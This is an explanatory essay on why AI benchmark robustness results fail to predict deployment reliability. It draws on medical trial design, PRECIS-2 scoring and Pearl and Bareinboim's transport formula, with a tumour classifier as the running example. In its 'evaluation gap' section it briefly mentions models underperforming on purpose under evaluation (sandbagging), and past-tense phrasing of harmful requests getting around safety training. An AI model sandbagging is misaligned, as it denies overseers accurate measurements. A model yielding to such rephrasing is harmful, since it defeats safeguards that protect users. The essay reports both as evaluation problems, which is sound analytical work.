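# Why benchmark robustness results fail to predict reliability in deployment

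## What a robustness claim says and what deployment requires

Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions with an answer key, or thousands of labelled photographs. To find out whether a good score depends on the particular items, testers often alter or replace the items and score the system again. If the score holds, they call the system robust. Many such systems have been less dependable in use than their scores suggested. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by the philosophers Grote, Genin and Sullivan, starts from the same pattern, in which models are accurate under training conditions and then fail, sometimes spectacularly, in real settings.

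A robustness claim is a statement that a system keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change in specified ways. For example, in a study funded by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Stanford laboratory evaluated more than 500 image models on three tasks: recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images, and classifying land use from satellite pictures. Some models learned their task from scratch, while others were first pre-trained on a loosely related task, such as filling in hidden patches of photographs. Pre-training raised a combined reliability score by over 10%, mainly because it made the models more robust.

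A hospital considering a tumour classifier built this way has a different question: how many tumours will the classifier miss among the hospital's patients, on its scanners, with its radiologists, over the next few years? *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for public comment from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, similarly asks how people measure the safety, effectiveness and reliability of AI devices in clinical use, and over what period. It notes that the evidence for many devices consists mainly of retrospective tests and static benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Medicine has long distinguished the two questions as efficacy (can a treatment work under controlled conditions?) and effectiveness (does it work in ordinary practice?).

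### Robustness, reliability and validity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and many later documents use its terms. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines a system as robust if it can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" and reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". NIST took both definitions from an international technical standard.

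Robustness compares a model's performance under two conditions and sets no minimum for either. A classifier that is right 60% of the time on both sharp and blurred images is perfectly robust to blur but too inaccurate to be useful in a clinic. Conversely, a number-plate reader that never fails in one well-lit car park but fails everywhere else is reliable in that car park without being robust.

Reliability implies a minimum level of performance, but someone has to specify that minimum, along with the length of time and the conditions. CSET criticizes the NIST definition for leaving open what performance is required and which circumstances matter. The Stanford team chose five measurements: accuracy on data like the training data, accuracy on slightly different data, the ability to flag unfamiliar data, resistance to inputs that an adversary has altered, and calibration. A model is well calibrated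 if its stated confidence matches how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, among images to which it gives less than a 1% chance of a tumour, fewer than 1% contain one.

Almost all of the training changes the team tried improved only one of the five measurements, with pre-training the main exception. CSET concludes that when a measured score improves, unmeasured performance, including performance in the real world, might not improve at all. All five measurements also concern a model's response to a set of images. Deployment reliability is how dependably a system does what its users need, over time, in the setting where they use it, so it also includes a radiologist's decision and a year of operation, which none of the five measurements cover.

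A common reason that benchmark robustness fails to predict reliability in deployment is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives later. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives the textbook example of a model that has learned to predict "cow" from grass. This shortcut works on photographs of cows in fields but fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. In the tumour example, the shift might be as small as a switch to another manufacturer's scanner.

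Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay in a job. An employer might read a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence, but even a perfectly accurate forecast would not measure diligence, because people also leave over working conditions or for better offers.

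External validity is the extent to which a finding holds for other people, settings, versions of the treatment and outcomes. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The disease has visible signs in the retina, and the software agreed closely with ophthalmologists on stored images, so its construct validity is good. This doesn't establish whether it can guide referrals in a particular clinic, because image quality and patients differ from place to place. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity. The network is a group of government evaluators from nine countries and the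 European Union.

### What a benchmark score estimates

Most benchmark scores are averages:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of items and sᵢ is the mark the scoring rule gives the system's answer on item i, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The marks also depend on the protocol, which covers how testers word the instructions, how many attempts they allow and which settings they choose. So the score estimates the average performance of one version of a system, on one sample of inputs, under one protocol and one scoring rule.

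Even within those limits, the average can be used to estimate two different quantities. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. If a system answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, the usual standard error (the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions) gives a 95% interval from roughly 74.5% to 85.5%. The difference between two language models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

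Statistics of this sort account for chance in which questions are sampled, but not for a change in the population they are sampled from, since generalized accuracy is still accuracy on questions like the benchmark's. In deployment, every term of the average can change.

In deployment, the inputs come from whoever uses the system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A benchmark with equal numbers of both would yield a score of 45.5%, which doesn't describe the experience of users in either country.

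The deployed system may also differ from the one that testers scored. Testers often score a model, while customers use a product that adds filters, web search and other software to it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One may have compressed the model to save computing power, and another may accept only shorter inputs. The network advises evaluators to record which provider they used, but this helps only buyers who use the same provider.

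Users usually care about a later outcome than the one a scoring rule can check. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through software tools with little supervision, wrote working code. A scoring rule that only checked whether the code worked would have recorded a success, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

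The result also depends on how people use the model's output. A radiologist may overrule a correct alert or accept a wrong one, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that a model's accuracy on its own does not reliably predict how well a person and the model will do together.

Finally, a benchmark measures performance at the time of the test, whereas NIST's definition of reliability covers a period of time. According to the FDA, a hospital's clinical practice, patient mix, incoming data, infrastructure, user habits and clinical guidelines can all change during that period. Any of these changes can lower performance even if the software stays the same.

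### Ranking, level and failures

A benchmark could predict three things about systems in use: which will do best, how well each will do, and how often and how badly each will fail. A benchmark's success at predicting one of these is weak evidence that it can predict the others.

Suppose two tumour classifiers score 92% and 88% on a benchmark, but are right only 75% and 71% of the time in a hospital. The benchmark ranked them correctly but overstated the accuracy of both by 17 points. A hospital that had already decided to buy one of them could still use the scores to choose the better one, but a hospital that required accuracy above 85% would spend money on a classifier that doesn't meet its requirement.

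Model rankings seem to carry over from one dataset to another better than accuracy figures do. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, drawing on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that dominated image recognition research for years. Models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on other image datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that was as unlike ImageNet as they could make it in everything but size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. Accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets.

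This is compatible with the Stanford result, in which an improvement on one measurement seldom brought an improvement on another. The ImageNot experiment compared accuracy with accuracy, while the Stanford team compared accuracy with different qualities, such as calibration. A ranking may hold on new data but change when a different quality is measured. Both studies compared tests with other tests and did not follow a system into a workplace, so they cannot settle whether rankings hold there.

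The frequency and severity of failures are even harder to infer from an average. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who have developed reliability metrics for AI agents, points out that accuracy treats all failures as equal, so an answer in the wrong format counts the same as a deleted production database. Accuracy also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. If a system always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, its users can learn to do those tasks themselves, but they have to check everything if it fails on a different tenth each time. An accuracy of 90% may therefore be good enough for a system that assists a person but inadequate for one that works alone.

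Two sets of test items in the NIST analysis show how an average can conceal this. The language models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, a model's results on the same question were fairly consistent, and most of the variation was between questions. On the logic problems, results on the same question varied more from one attempt to the next, so a user would find it much harder to learn which ones to avoid.

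A benchmark may miss rare failures entirely. A fault that occurs independently once in 10,000 cases will be absent from a 500-item benchmark about 95% of the time, yet a hospital network that processes 1,000 scans a day would encounter it every ten days on average. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using worst-case statistics instead of mean accuracy for risk assessments. This is sensible, though the worst case in a sample may be less severe than the worst case in deployment.

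### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Their review covers evidence published before December 2025, and they attribute the gap to three limitations of current testing.

Many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are supposed to measure, a failure of construct validity. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often find the right option by a shortcut, so its score exaggerates its ability. Scores can also be too high because of contamination, which occurs when the training data includes the test questions and the model may have memorised the answers. Most developers do not track or disclose contamination. Scores can also understate ability. In experiments, some models have done worse under evaluation than in other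 contexts, which researchers call sandbagging.

Benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a system will behave in deployment, even when the test measures something genuine. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, since the researchers found the errors by experiment. The study does show that the standard benchmarks were the wrong tests for this fault.

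A medical study that the review cites comes closer to field evidence. It found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. That figure is the total number of interactions, so it doesn't by itself show how often such responses occurred.

Finally, testing before deployment cannot anticipate every way a general-purpose system will fail, because people use such systems for so many things. For instance, researchers have shown that putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training. Developers can test for this once they know about it, but they cannot test for phrasings that nobody has tried yet.

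## Explanatory and pragmatic trials in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced a similar gap between tests and ordinary use. Their standard test of a treatment is the randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. This makes the groups comparable, so a large difference in outcomes probably comes from the treatments. But random assignment doesn't show whether the result will hold for patients, staff and clinics outside the trial.

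In 1967 two French statisticians, Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch, traced part of this problem to confusion about what trials are for. They argued that most trials were poorly designed from the start because researchers had not decided whether they wanted to understand a treatment or choose between treatments. An explanatory trial tests whether a treatment acts as researchers think it does, by comparing strictly defined treatments in patients likely to show any difference. A pragmatic trial tests which treatment to prefer, by comparing treatments as doctors would really give them, in the patients who would really receive them.

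Singer and Vincent (2026), in *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?*, say that explanatory trials measure efficacy and pragmatic trials measure effectiveness. The two can differ widely when patients don't receive an efficacious treatment in ordinary practice. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial of gentler mechanical ventilation for patients with failing lungs. Ten academic centres ran it with extra staff and equipment, and hospitals then had trouble adopting the method in ordinary practice. Singer and Vincent report that compliance with the recommended breath size was only 20–39% in three later British trials.

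### One drug, two comparison groups

Schwartz and Lellouch explained their distinction with an invented example, which *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials*, a history in the James Lind Library, retells. A new drug may make tumours more sensitive to radiotherapy. Patients have to take it for 30 days first, so their radiotherapy starts a month late. The researchers must decide when the comparison group should start. There are three possible groups:

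- A: radiotherapy at once
- B: radiotherapy after a 30-day wait, without the drug
- C: the drug for 30 days, then radiotherapy

An explanatory trial compares C with B. Both groups wait, so the drug is the only difference between them. A pragmatic trial compares C with A, because no doctor would make a patient wait a month for nothing. If each letter stands for the share of patients who survive, then

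C − A = (C − B) + (B − A)

The practical benefit is the effect of the drug plus the effect of the delay, which is probably harmful. Suppose that 60% of patients survive in group A, 50% in B and 57% in C. In the explanatory trial, which compares C with B, the drug raises survival by 7 percentage points. In the pragmatic trial, which compares C with A, the new regimen lowers survival by 3 points. Both results are correct, because the drug raises survival by less than the delay lowers it.

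Schwartz and Lellouch noted that an explanatory trial always answers the scientific question but answers the practical one only for some results, and that the reverse is true of a pragmatic trial. This follows from the equation if waiting never helps. If the drug has no effect in the explanatory trial, the regimen can't be worth a month's delay, which also answers the practical question. If the drug does help, the regimen may or may not be worth the delay. In a pragmatic trial, a regimen that does better than the alternative must contain a drug that works, but one that does worse may or may not.

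A trial with all three groups would answer both questions, though it would need more patients and an ethical case for making some of them wait. Researchers have chosen differently in practice. In some trials of short and long courses of radiotherapy before cancer surgery, both groups had an equal delay, while in others the short-course patients had surgery straight away.

Most robustness tests are designed like explanatory trials. Testers run a classifier on the same images with and without blur to isolate the effect of blur on the classifier. A hospital choosing whether to buy the classifier needs a pragmatic comparison between its radiologists using the software, with any extra alerts and delays, and its radiologists working as they do now.

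The two aims also call for different analyses when patients stop taking their treatment, as some always do. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, another James Lind Library history, explains that Schwartz and Lellouch would keep such patients in a pragmatic analysis, because patients in ordinary care stop too. In an explanatory trial, they saw a case for excluding such patients as unsuitable for the treatment. Excluding patients can change the result. In a trial of the drug Anturane in heart patients, the results submitted to the FDA omitted some participants, and when a statistician put them back, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. Regulators now expect even explanatory trials to use an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the group to which they were randomly assigned.

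Schwartz and Lellouch also thought that the two kinds of trial should guard against different mistakes. Explanatory researchers try to avoid reporting a difference that doesn't exist or missing one that does. A doctor who must choose between two otherwise equally acceptable treatments loses nothing by choosing either if they work equally well, and only needs to avoid the worse one. Designing a trial to guard against only that error would cut the number of patients needed by more than half, though trialists seem never to have taken up the idea. A hospital that has already decided to buy one of two equally priced tumour classifiers likewise only needs to avoid the worse one.

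### Nine design choices

Few trials are wholly explanatory or wholly pragmatic. Loudon and colleagues developed PRECIS-2 (Pragmatic-Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary) so that research teams could check whether a planned trial suits its purpose. More than 80 trialists, clinicians and policymakers helped develop the tool, which replaced a 2009 version. A team compares nine features of the design, called domains, with usual care, meaning what would happen without a trial, and scores each from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). Teams leave a domain blank if they are uncertain or it doesn't apply. The table gives the developers' own scores for some published trials.

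| Domain | Question for the raters | Trials and their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | How similar are participants to the people who would get the treatment in usual care? | Hospital specialists confirmed a facial palsy that family doctors normally diagnose: 2. Rural South African clinics accepted a rough diagnosis of asthma: 5 |
| Recruitment | How much extra effort goes into finding participants? | Researchers found asthma patients by postal questionnaire: 2, rising to 3 once they also recruited at clinic visits |
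| Setting | How different is the place from the usual one? | One army medical centre treated shoulder pain: 2. Twenty-five British general practices treated respiratory infections: 5 |
| Organisation | How different are the staff, expertise and resources? | The ventilation trial added staff and equipment: 1. A glaucoma trial used the normal clinic and surgeons: 5 |
| Flexibility (delivery) | How much freedom do providers have? | A detailed protocol governed a drug given at caesarean sections: 2. Therapists treating depression had no set timetable: 5 |
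| Flexibility (adherence) | How hard do researchers push participants to keep to the treatment? | Autistic children could respond to music therapy in their own way: 5 |
| Follow-up | How closely do researchers monitor participants? | Surgical patients had 72 hours of heart monitoring and extra blood tests: 1. Pain patients filled in postal questionnaires twice in a year: 4 |
| Primary outcome | How much does the main outcome matter to participants? | Three experts graded photographs of patients' faces: 1 |
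| Primary analysis | How much of the data counts? | Researchers excluded patients who had not taken their cholesterol drug: 2. Researchers kept all pain patients in their assigned groups: 5 |

### Scoring a robustness benchmark

Suppose testers take 5,000 tumour scans with known diagnoses from a public archive. They run a classifier on the scans, then on copies with added blur and noise, and report how far its accuracy falls. A hospital wants to use the result to decide whether to buy the classifier. PRECIS-2 is designed for randomised trials with a usual-care group, and this benchmark has neither randomisation nor a usual-care group. The scores below therefore apply the tool by analogy. They are original to this report, and no second rater has checked them.

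Eligibility gets a 2 because an archive of scans with known diagnoses tends to leave out cases on which experts disagreed and images that nobody could read, and a hospital receives both. The facial palsy trial also got a 2, because specialists had confirmed every case. Adding blur and noise makes the scans more varied, but only in ways the testers thought of.

Recruitment has no clear counterpart, because it concerns the effort made to persuade people to take part, and using archived scans requires no such effort. The choice of archive matters, but it already affects the scores for eligibility and setting, so recruitment is best left blank.

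Setting, organisation and flexibility of delivery each score 1. The test takes place on the testers' computers, not in a clinic. Engineers who know the software prepare every image in the right format, whereas a hospital would rely on its radiographers and IT department. Image preparation shouldn't lower the score if the supplier sells it as part of the product, because PRECIS-2 treats essential resources as part of the treatment. The testers also use one fixed procedure for all 5,000 scans, while radiologists would decide for themselves when to consult the software and what else to look at.

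Flexibility of adherence is harder to score, because the benchmark has no radiologist who could ignore the classifier. Every output counts as if somebody had acted on it. A score of 1 is more informative than leaving the domain blank, because the test imposes perfect adherence that the hospital won't have. Loudon and colleagues advise leaving it blank for operations on unconscious patients, but those patients can't fail to comply in usual care either, whereas radiologists often overrule software.

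The follow-up domain should also stay blank, because a benchmark ends when the classifier produces its output and nobody finds out what happened next. PRECIS-2 gives higher scores to trials that have little extra contact with patients, since frequent check-ups can change their care. A mechanical reading of the guidance would therefore give a benchmark, which involves no contact, a 5. But in a medical trial with little contact, researchers still find out what happened to the patients, often from their records.

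The primary outcome gets a 1. Patients care whether a doctor finds their tumour in time to treat it. Agreement with an archive's labels is a proxy for that, and the fall in accuracy under blur is even less direct. A test of spreadsheet software that checks whether a formula gives the right total could reasonably get a 4, because the right total is close to what the user wants.

Primary analysis gets a 5 if the testers count every scan and mark a crash or a missing answer as wrong, which is equivalent to intention to treat. If they drop the scans with crashes or missing answers, the score should fall to 2, as it did for the cholesterol trial.

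Six of the seven scores are 1 or 2, so for the hospital's purpose this is a strongly explanatory test. Adding more kinds of blur would broaden the robustness claim without raising any of the scores. Testing on unaltered scans from other hospitals might raise the scores for eligibility and perhaps setting, but would not change those for organisation, delivery, adherence and outcome.

Loudon and colleagues stress that a design should match its aim, and this benchmark's design suits an engineer who wants to know whether blur harms a classifier. *The importance of decision intent* argues that trials should not be classified as explanatory or pragmatic by their design scores alone, because the researchers' intention also matters. A buyer makes a mistake by treating an explanatory result as the answer to a pragmatic question. Schwartz and Lellouch thought that trialists often made this mistake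 themselves, by adopting explanatory designs out of habit when they wanted to guide treatment.

### How well raters agree

Scores like these are useful only if different people would give similar ones. In *Use of PRECIS ratings in the National Institutes of Health*, Johnson, Neta and colleagues (2016) had eight trained raters score each of five trials from a US government programme for pragmatic research. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than disagreement among raters. The values for the five trials ranged from 0.05 to 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement.

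The tool's developers, Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues (2017), obtained much better figures in *The PRECIS-2 tool has good interrater reliability and reasonable discriminant validity*. They recruited 19 experienced raters and chose 15 trial plans that ranged from very explanatory to very pragmatic. Seven of the nine domains had correlations above 0.65. Recruitment (0.60) and adherence (0.57) had lower correlations, partly because the plans contained little information about them.

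The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Johnson and colleagues calculated agreement across the domains of a single trial, and all five of their trials were fairly pragmatic, which left few real differences for raters to detect. The developers calculated agreement for one domain at a time, across trials they had picked for their variety. Their figures also seem to be for the average score of a whole panel, since one confidence interval, for seven raters, extends to −0.54, which is impossible for the single-rater version of the statistic. One person's score is far less reliable than a panel's average: by the standard conversion, a correlation of 0.66 for the average of 12 raters corresponds to about 0.14 for one rater, and 0.89 to about 0.40.

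Later evidence supports this. Willis, Shiely and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective use of the Pragmatic-Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary-2 trial design tool*, had two pairs of reviewers score 30 published trials. Agreement within pairs, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), never exceeded 0.33, and agreement between the pairs' joint scores was no better. But in eight domains, reviewers' scores were within one point of each other more than 70% of the time.

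People also score the same trial differently at different times. In *Framing the conversation* (Lipman, Loudon and colleagues, 2017), the leaders of five trials scored their own trials twice, 14 months apart. Of the 45 scores, 24 changed, but only three changed because the trial's design had. Researchers may also be biased when they score their own trials. *Making clinical trials more relevant* (Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of weight-loss trials in which researchers rated their own trials as more pragmatic than outsiders did, but Johnson and colleagues looked for such a pattern and found none.

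For the tumour benchmark, this means that the difference between a 1 and a 2 is within the noise, but the difference between the 1 for setting and the 5 for analysis probably isn't. It would also be wise to have someone other than the benchmark's builders do the scoring. PRECIS-2 is meant mainly to help a team discuss a design before the study begins, and disagreement does less harm there because it shows the team what they have yet to settle.

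### Objections to the distinction

Some philosophers of medicine think the distinction between explanatory and pragmatic trials is confused. On this view, calling a treatment effective means predicting how it will do in particular patients. No single trial can support that prediction, because it also requires knowing how the treatment acts and how the new patients differ from those in the trial. A trial can have every pragmatic feature and still be a poor basis for prediction, and some of those features may make prediction harder. For example, if patients take a drug irregularly and know they are taking it, researchers will struggle to tell what caused the result.

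This is a good objection to treating "pragmatic" as another word for "generalisable". It is a weaker objection to PRECIS-2, which defines pragmatism as a close match between the setting of the trial and the setting where people will apply its results. A trial in highly specialised intensive care units is pragmatic for those units and more explanatory for all others. Similarly, a field study of a tumour classifier in one hospital would not by itself show how well the classifier will work in another.

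Singer and Vincent blame excessive pragmatism for many of the inconclusive trials in intensive care. Three trials, with nearly 4,000 patients in total, compared higher and lower blood-pressure targets for patients with dangerously low pressure, and left ordinary bedside staff to adjust the drugs. Most patients did not stay within their targets, and in two of the trials the groups' blood pressures overlapped heavily. The two targets may be equally good, or the groups may have received much the same treatment. Singer and Vincent also argue that larger trials would not necessarily help, because a treatment that benefits some patients and harms others can have an average effect near zero at any sample size.

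A pragmatic trial can show that ordinary staff can't hit a target, which a hospital needs to know before adopting that target. But the hospital would still not know whether to abandon the target or train its staff. Similarly, if a tumour classifier made no difference in a field trial, it might be inaccurate on the hospital's scans, or the radiologists might be ignoring it. A controlled test on those scans would help to tell the two apart.

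Defenders of the distinction accept that medicine needs both kinds of evidence. Schwartz and Lellouch wrote that most real problems have explanatory and pragmatic elements, and *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials* describes how studies generally move from explanatory to pragmatic as a treatment approaches ordinary use. Researchers can often combine the two. The LIPID trial, for example, randomised 9,000 patients in a simple comparison and measured the artery walls of 400 of them in detail to study how statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, worked. A hospital trying out a tumour classifier could likewise follow all its patients in ordinary care and re-run a few hundred of their scans under controlled conditions.

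## When a finding carries over to another setting

A hospital that reads about a successful trial of a tumour classifier elsewhere still has to judge the trial's external validity. In a 1963 book on experimental design, Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley defined this as the question of "to what populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables" an effect generalises. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) quote that definition in *External Validity*, along with a narrower one from the economist Charles Manski. He calls an experiment externally valid if the treated group's outcomes match those an actual programme would produce. Manski's definition is more useful to a buyer such as the hospital, because it concerns one particular programme.

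William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Campbell later asked whether a causal relationship holds over variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adopts their 2002 account. For the tumour classifier, the persons include radiologists as well as patients, and the settings include hospitals with other scanners. The treatment is a particular version of the software, which the supplier may update. A trial whose outcome was the number of tumours detected does not show whether patients lived longer. The guidelines recommend that each study state the population, task, organisation and AI version for which its findings should hold.

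A list like this helps researchers notice differences, but not judge which ones matter or by how much. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that the literature consists mainly of "threats", or explanations of what may go wrong, and rarely offers "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which a result would carry over. They suggest that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism of it. Similarly, a developer who warns that benchmark results may not generalise, but still advertises them to hospitals, is relying on an unstated assumption that they will.

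### What randomisation leaves open

In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue that people credit randomised trials with things that randomisation doesn't provide. A trial's result is the difference between the average outcomes of two groups, and it has two parts:

difference between groups = average treatment effect + imbalance in other causes

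Random assignment makes the imbalance between groups zero on average over endless imaginary repetitions of a trial. In the one trial researchers actually run, chance may still put more of the sicker patients in one group. In *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials* (2018), a reply to their critics, Deaton and Cartwright compare this to an archer who misses two feet to the left half the time and two feet to the right the other half, and so is unbiased but never hits the target. Large samples make a bad imbalance less likely, and the standard error indicates its probable size, but neither helps if the groups are treated differently after assignment. The statistician Stephen Senn, in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain* (2018), considers some of their criticisms of randomisation invalid, though he much prefers what they write about generalising results.

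Even a perfect trial measures the average effect only for the people who took part, who are often those who were available and willing. Whether that average holds for anyone else depends on support factors, the conditions a cause needs to produce its effect. For example, a television left on can burn down a house, but only with something like faulty wiring and tinder nearby. If wᵢ stands for person i's support factors and θ(wᵢ) for the effect of the treatment on that person, the average treatment effect is the average of θ(wᵢ) over everyone in the trial. Another population will have the same average effect only if its own values of θ(wᵢ) have the same average.

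For a tumour classifier, the support factors might include a radiologist with time to review each alert and a biopsy appointment soon afterwards. A hospital with neither could install the same software and get the same alerts without helping any patients. *When randomization is not enough* applies the same idea to beta-blockers, heart drugs on which trials have disagreed. The drugs reliably lower the heart's demand for oxygen, but whether this benefits patients depends on the other conditions of their care.

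Conditional cash transfers, which pay families to send their children to school or to clinics, are a favourable case. Deaton and Cartwright accept that they work in many countries and explain that people like money, most don't much mind their children going to school, and schools are near enough to attend. All but four of 29 estimates of the effect on school attendance were positive, but the full set ranged from −8 to +38 percentage points. A government could reasonably predict that a new scheme would raise attendance, but not by how much.

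Even several successes in a row may not show that a finding will carry over to another setting. In six countries, researchers tested a programme that gave very poor families livestock, training and other support. They found largely positive effects everywhere except Honduras, where the chickens died. Another team failed to reproduce the result in South India, where the comparison group had access to much the same benefits. Similarly, a tumour classifier may add little in a hospital whose radiologists already use a good one.

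Scaling up an intervention can change its effect even in the population where it was tested. Deaton and Cartwright imagine a trial in which a new way of using fertiliser raises cocoa farmers' yields and incomes. If every cocoa farmer adopts it, the extra cocoa lowers the price, and farmers may end up poorer. The price didn't change during the trial because too few farmers took part to affect it.

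### The transport formula

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim set out to state exactly when a result can move from one population to another, which they call transportability. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only difference that matters, the answer is

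P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summed over all values of z

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the treatment. The expression do(x) means that somebody sets the treatment, as an experimenter does, whereas x alone would mean that people happened to choose it.
- y is the outcome, such as recovery.
- z is the stratum, here an age group.
- P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome in Los Angeles among treated people in age group z. The vertical bar means "given".
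- P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers in age group z. The asterisk marks the new population.
- P*(y | do(x)) is the probability of the outcome in New York if everyone there received the treatment.

Researchers take the result for each age group in Los Angeles, weight it by that group's share of the population in New York, and add up the weighted results. They do this once for treated people and once for untreated people, then subtract the second total from the first to get the effect of the treatment. Demographers have used such weighted averages for about a century, and Pearl and Bareinboim wanted to know what justifies them.

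One assumption is that the result within each stratum is the same in both places, so that a treated 70-year-old in New York has the same chance of recovery as one in Los Angeles. Another is that every stratum in the new population also appears in the trial. If the trial included nobody over 80, there is no result to multiply by the share of New Yorkers over 80. The treatment must also leave z unchanged. Age meets this condition, but the length of a chatbot conversation would not, because the chatbot's answers affect how long people keep talking.

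The assumption that results are equal within strata can fail in a way that the data don't reveal. Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age, and found that proficiency differs between the two cities. Proficiency doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome, but it varies with age, which does matter. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos and merely learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so no statistical analysis of them can show whether the result needs adjusting.

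Pearl and Bareinboim therefore ask researchers to draw what they know in a selection diagram, with arrows from causes to effects and a square pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. Leaving out a square means assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both. Researchers then use a set of algebraic rules, the do-calculus, to work out whether the result can be carried over and by what formula. Pearl and Bareinboim have proved the method complete for the effect of a treatment on a whole population, which means that if it yields no formula, none exists without further assumptions.

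### Splitting a fall in accuracy

The formula also applies to a benchmark if x is running the system on an input, y is a correct answer and z is the type of input. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of easy inputs and 60% of hard ones in a benchmark where 80% of inputs are easy. In the field, only 40% of inputs are easy, and its accuracy on hard ones falls to 45%.

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Overall accuracy |
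|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 80% of inputs, 95% right | 20% of inputs, 60% right | 88% |
| Field mix, benchmark accuracies | 40% of inputs, 95% right | 60% of inputs, 60% right | 74% |
| Field mix, field accuracies | 40% of inputs, 95% right | 60% of inputs, 45% right | 65% |

Of the 23 points lost, 14 come from the mix of inputs and 9 from the system's worse performance on hard inputs. A buyer can correct for the 14 points before deployment by sorting a sample of its own inputs into easy and hard, which doesn't require knowing the right answers, and reweighting the benchmark results to match that mix. This gives a forecast of 74%. Reweighting can't correct for the other 9 points because the benchmark contains no information about them. Somebody has to check the system's answers on hard inputs from the field to find them.

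The split depends on which change is counted first. If accuracy on hard inputs falls first, while the mix is still 80/20, overall accuracy drops from 88% to 85%, a loss of 3 points, and the change of mix then accounts for 20. Six points result from the two changes together, since hard inputs become both more common and harder. The order in the table is the useful one for a forecast, because the 9 points equal the error that remains after reweighting.

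Real inputs rarely come labelled as easy or hard, and the label a buyer sorts them by may have the same problem as language proficiency in the New York example. If a hospital's radiographers mark scans as "poor quality" more readily than the benchmark's builders did, the hospital's poor scans will be easier than the benchmark's, and reweighting will make the forecast too low. Field logs can also be misleading if they cover only the scans that puzzled radiologists enough to run the software. The formula uses do(x) because accuracy on inputs that people chose may differ from accuracy on all inputs.

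Strata missing from the benchmark cause a different problem. Suppose that 40% of field inputs are easy, 50% are hard, and 10% come from a type of scanner that the benchmark doesn't include. Even if the benchmark accuracies hold for the easy and hard inputs, the buyer can only say that overall accuracy will be between 68% (if the system gets all of the new scans wrong) and 78% (if it gets them all right).

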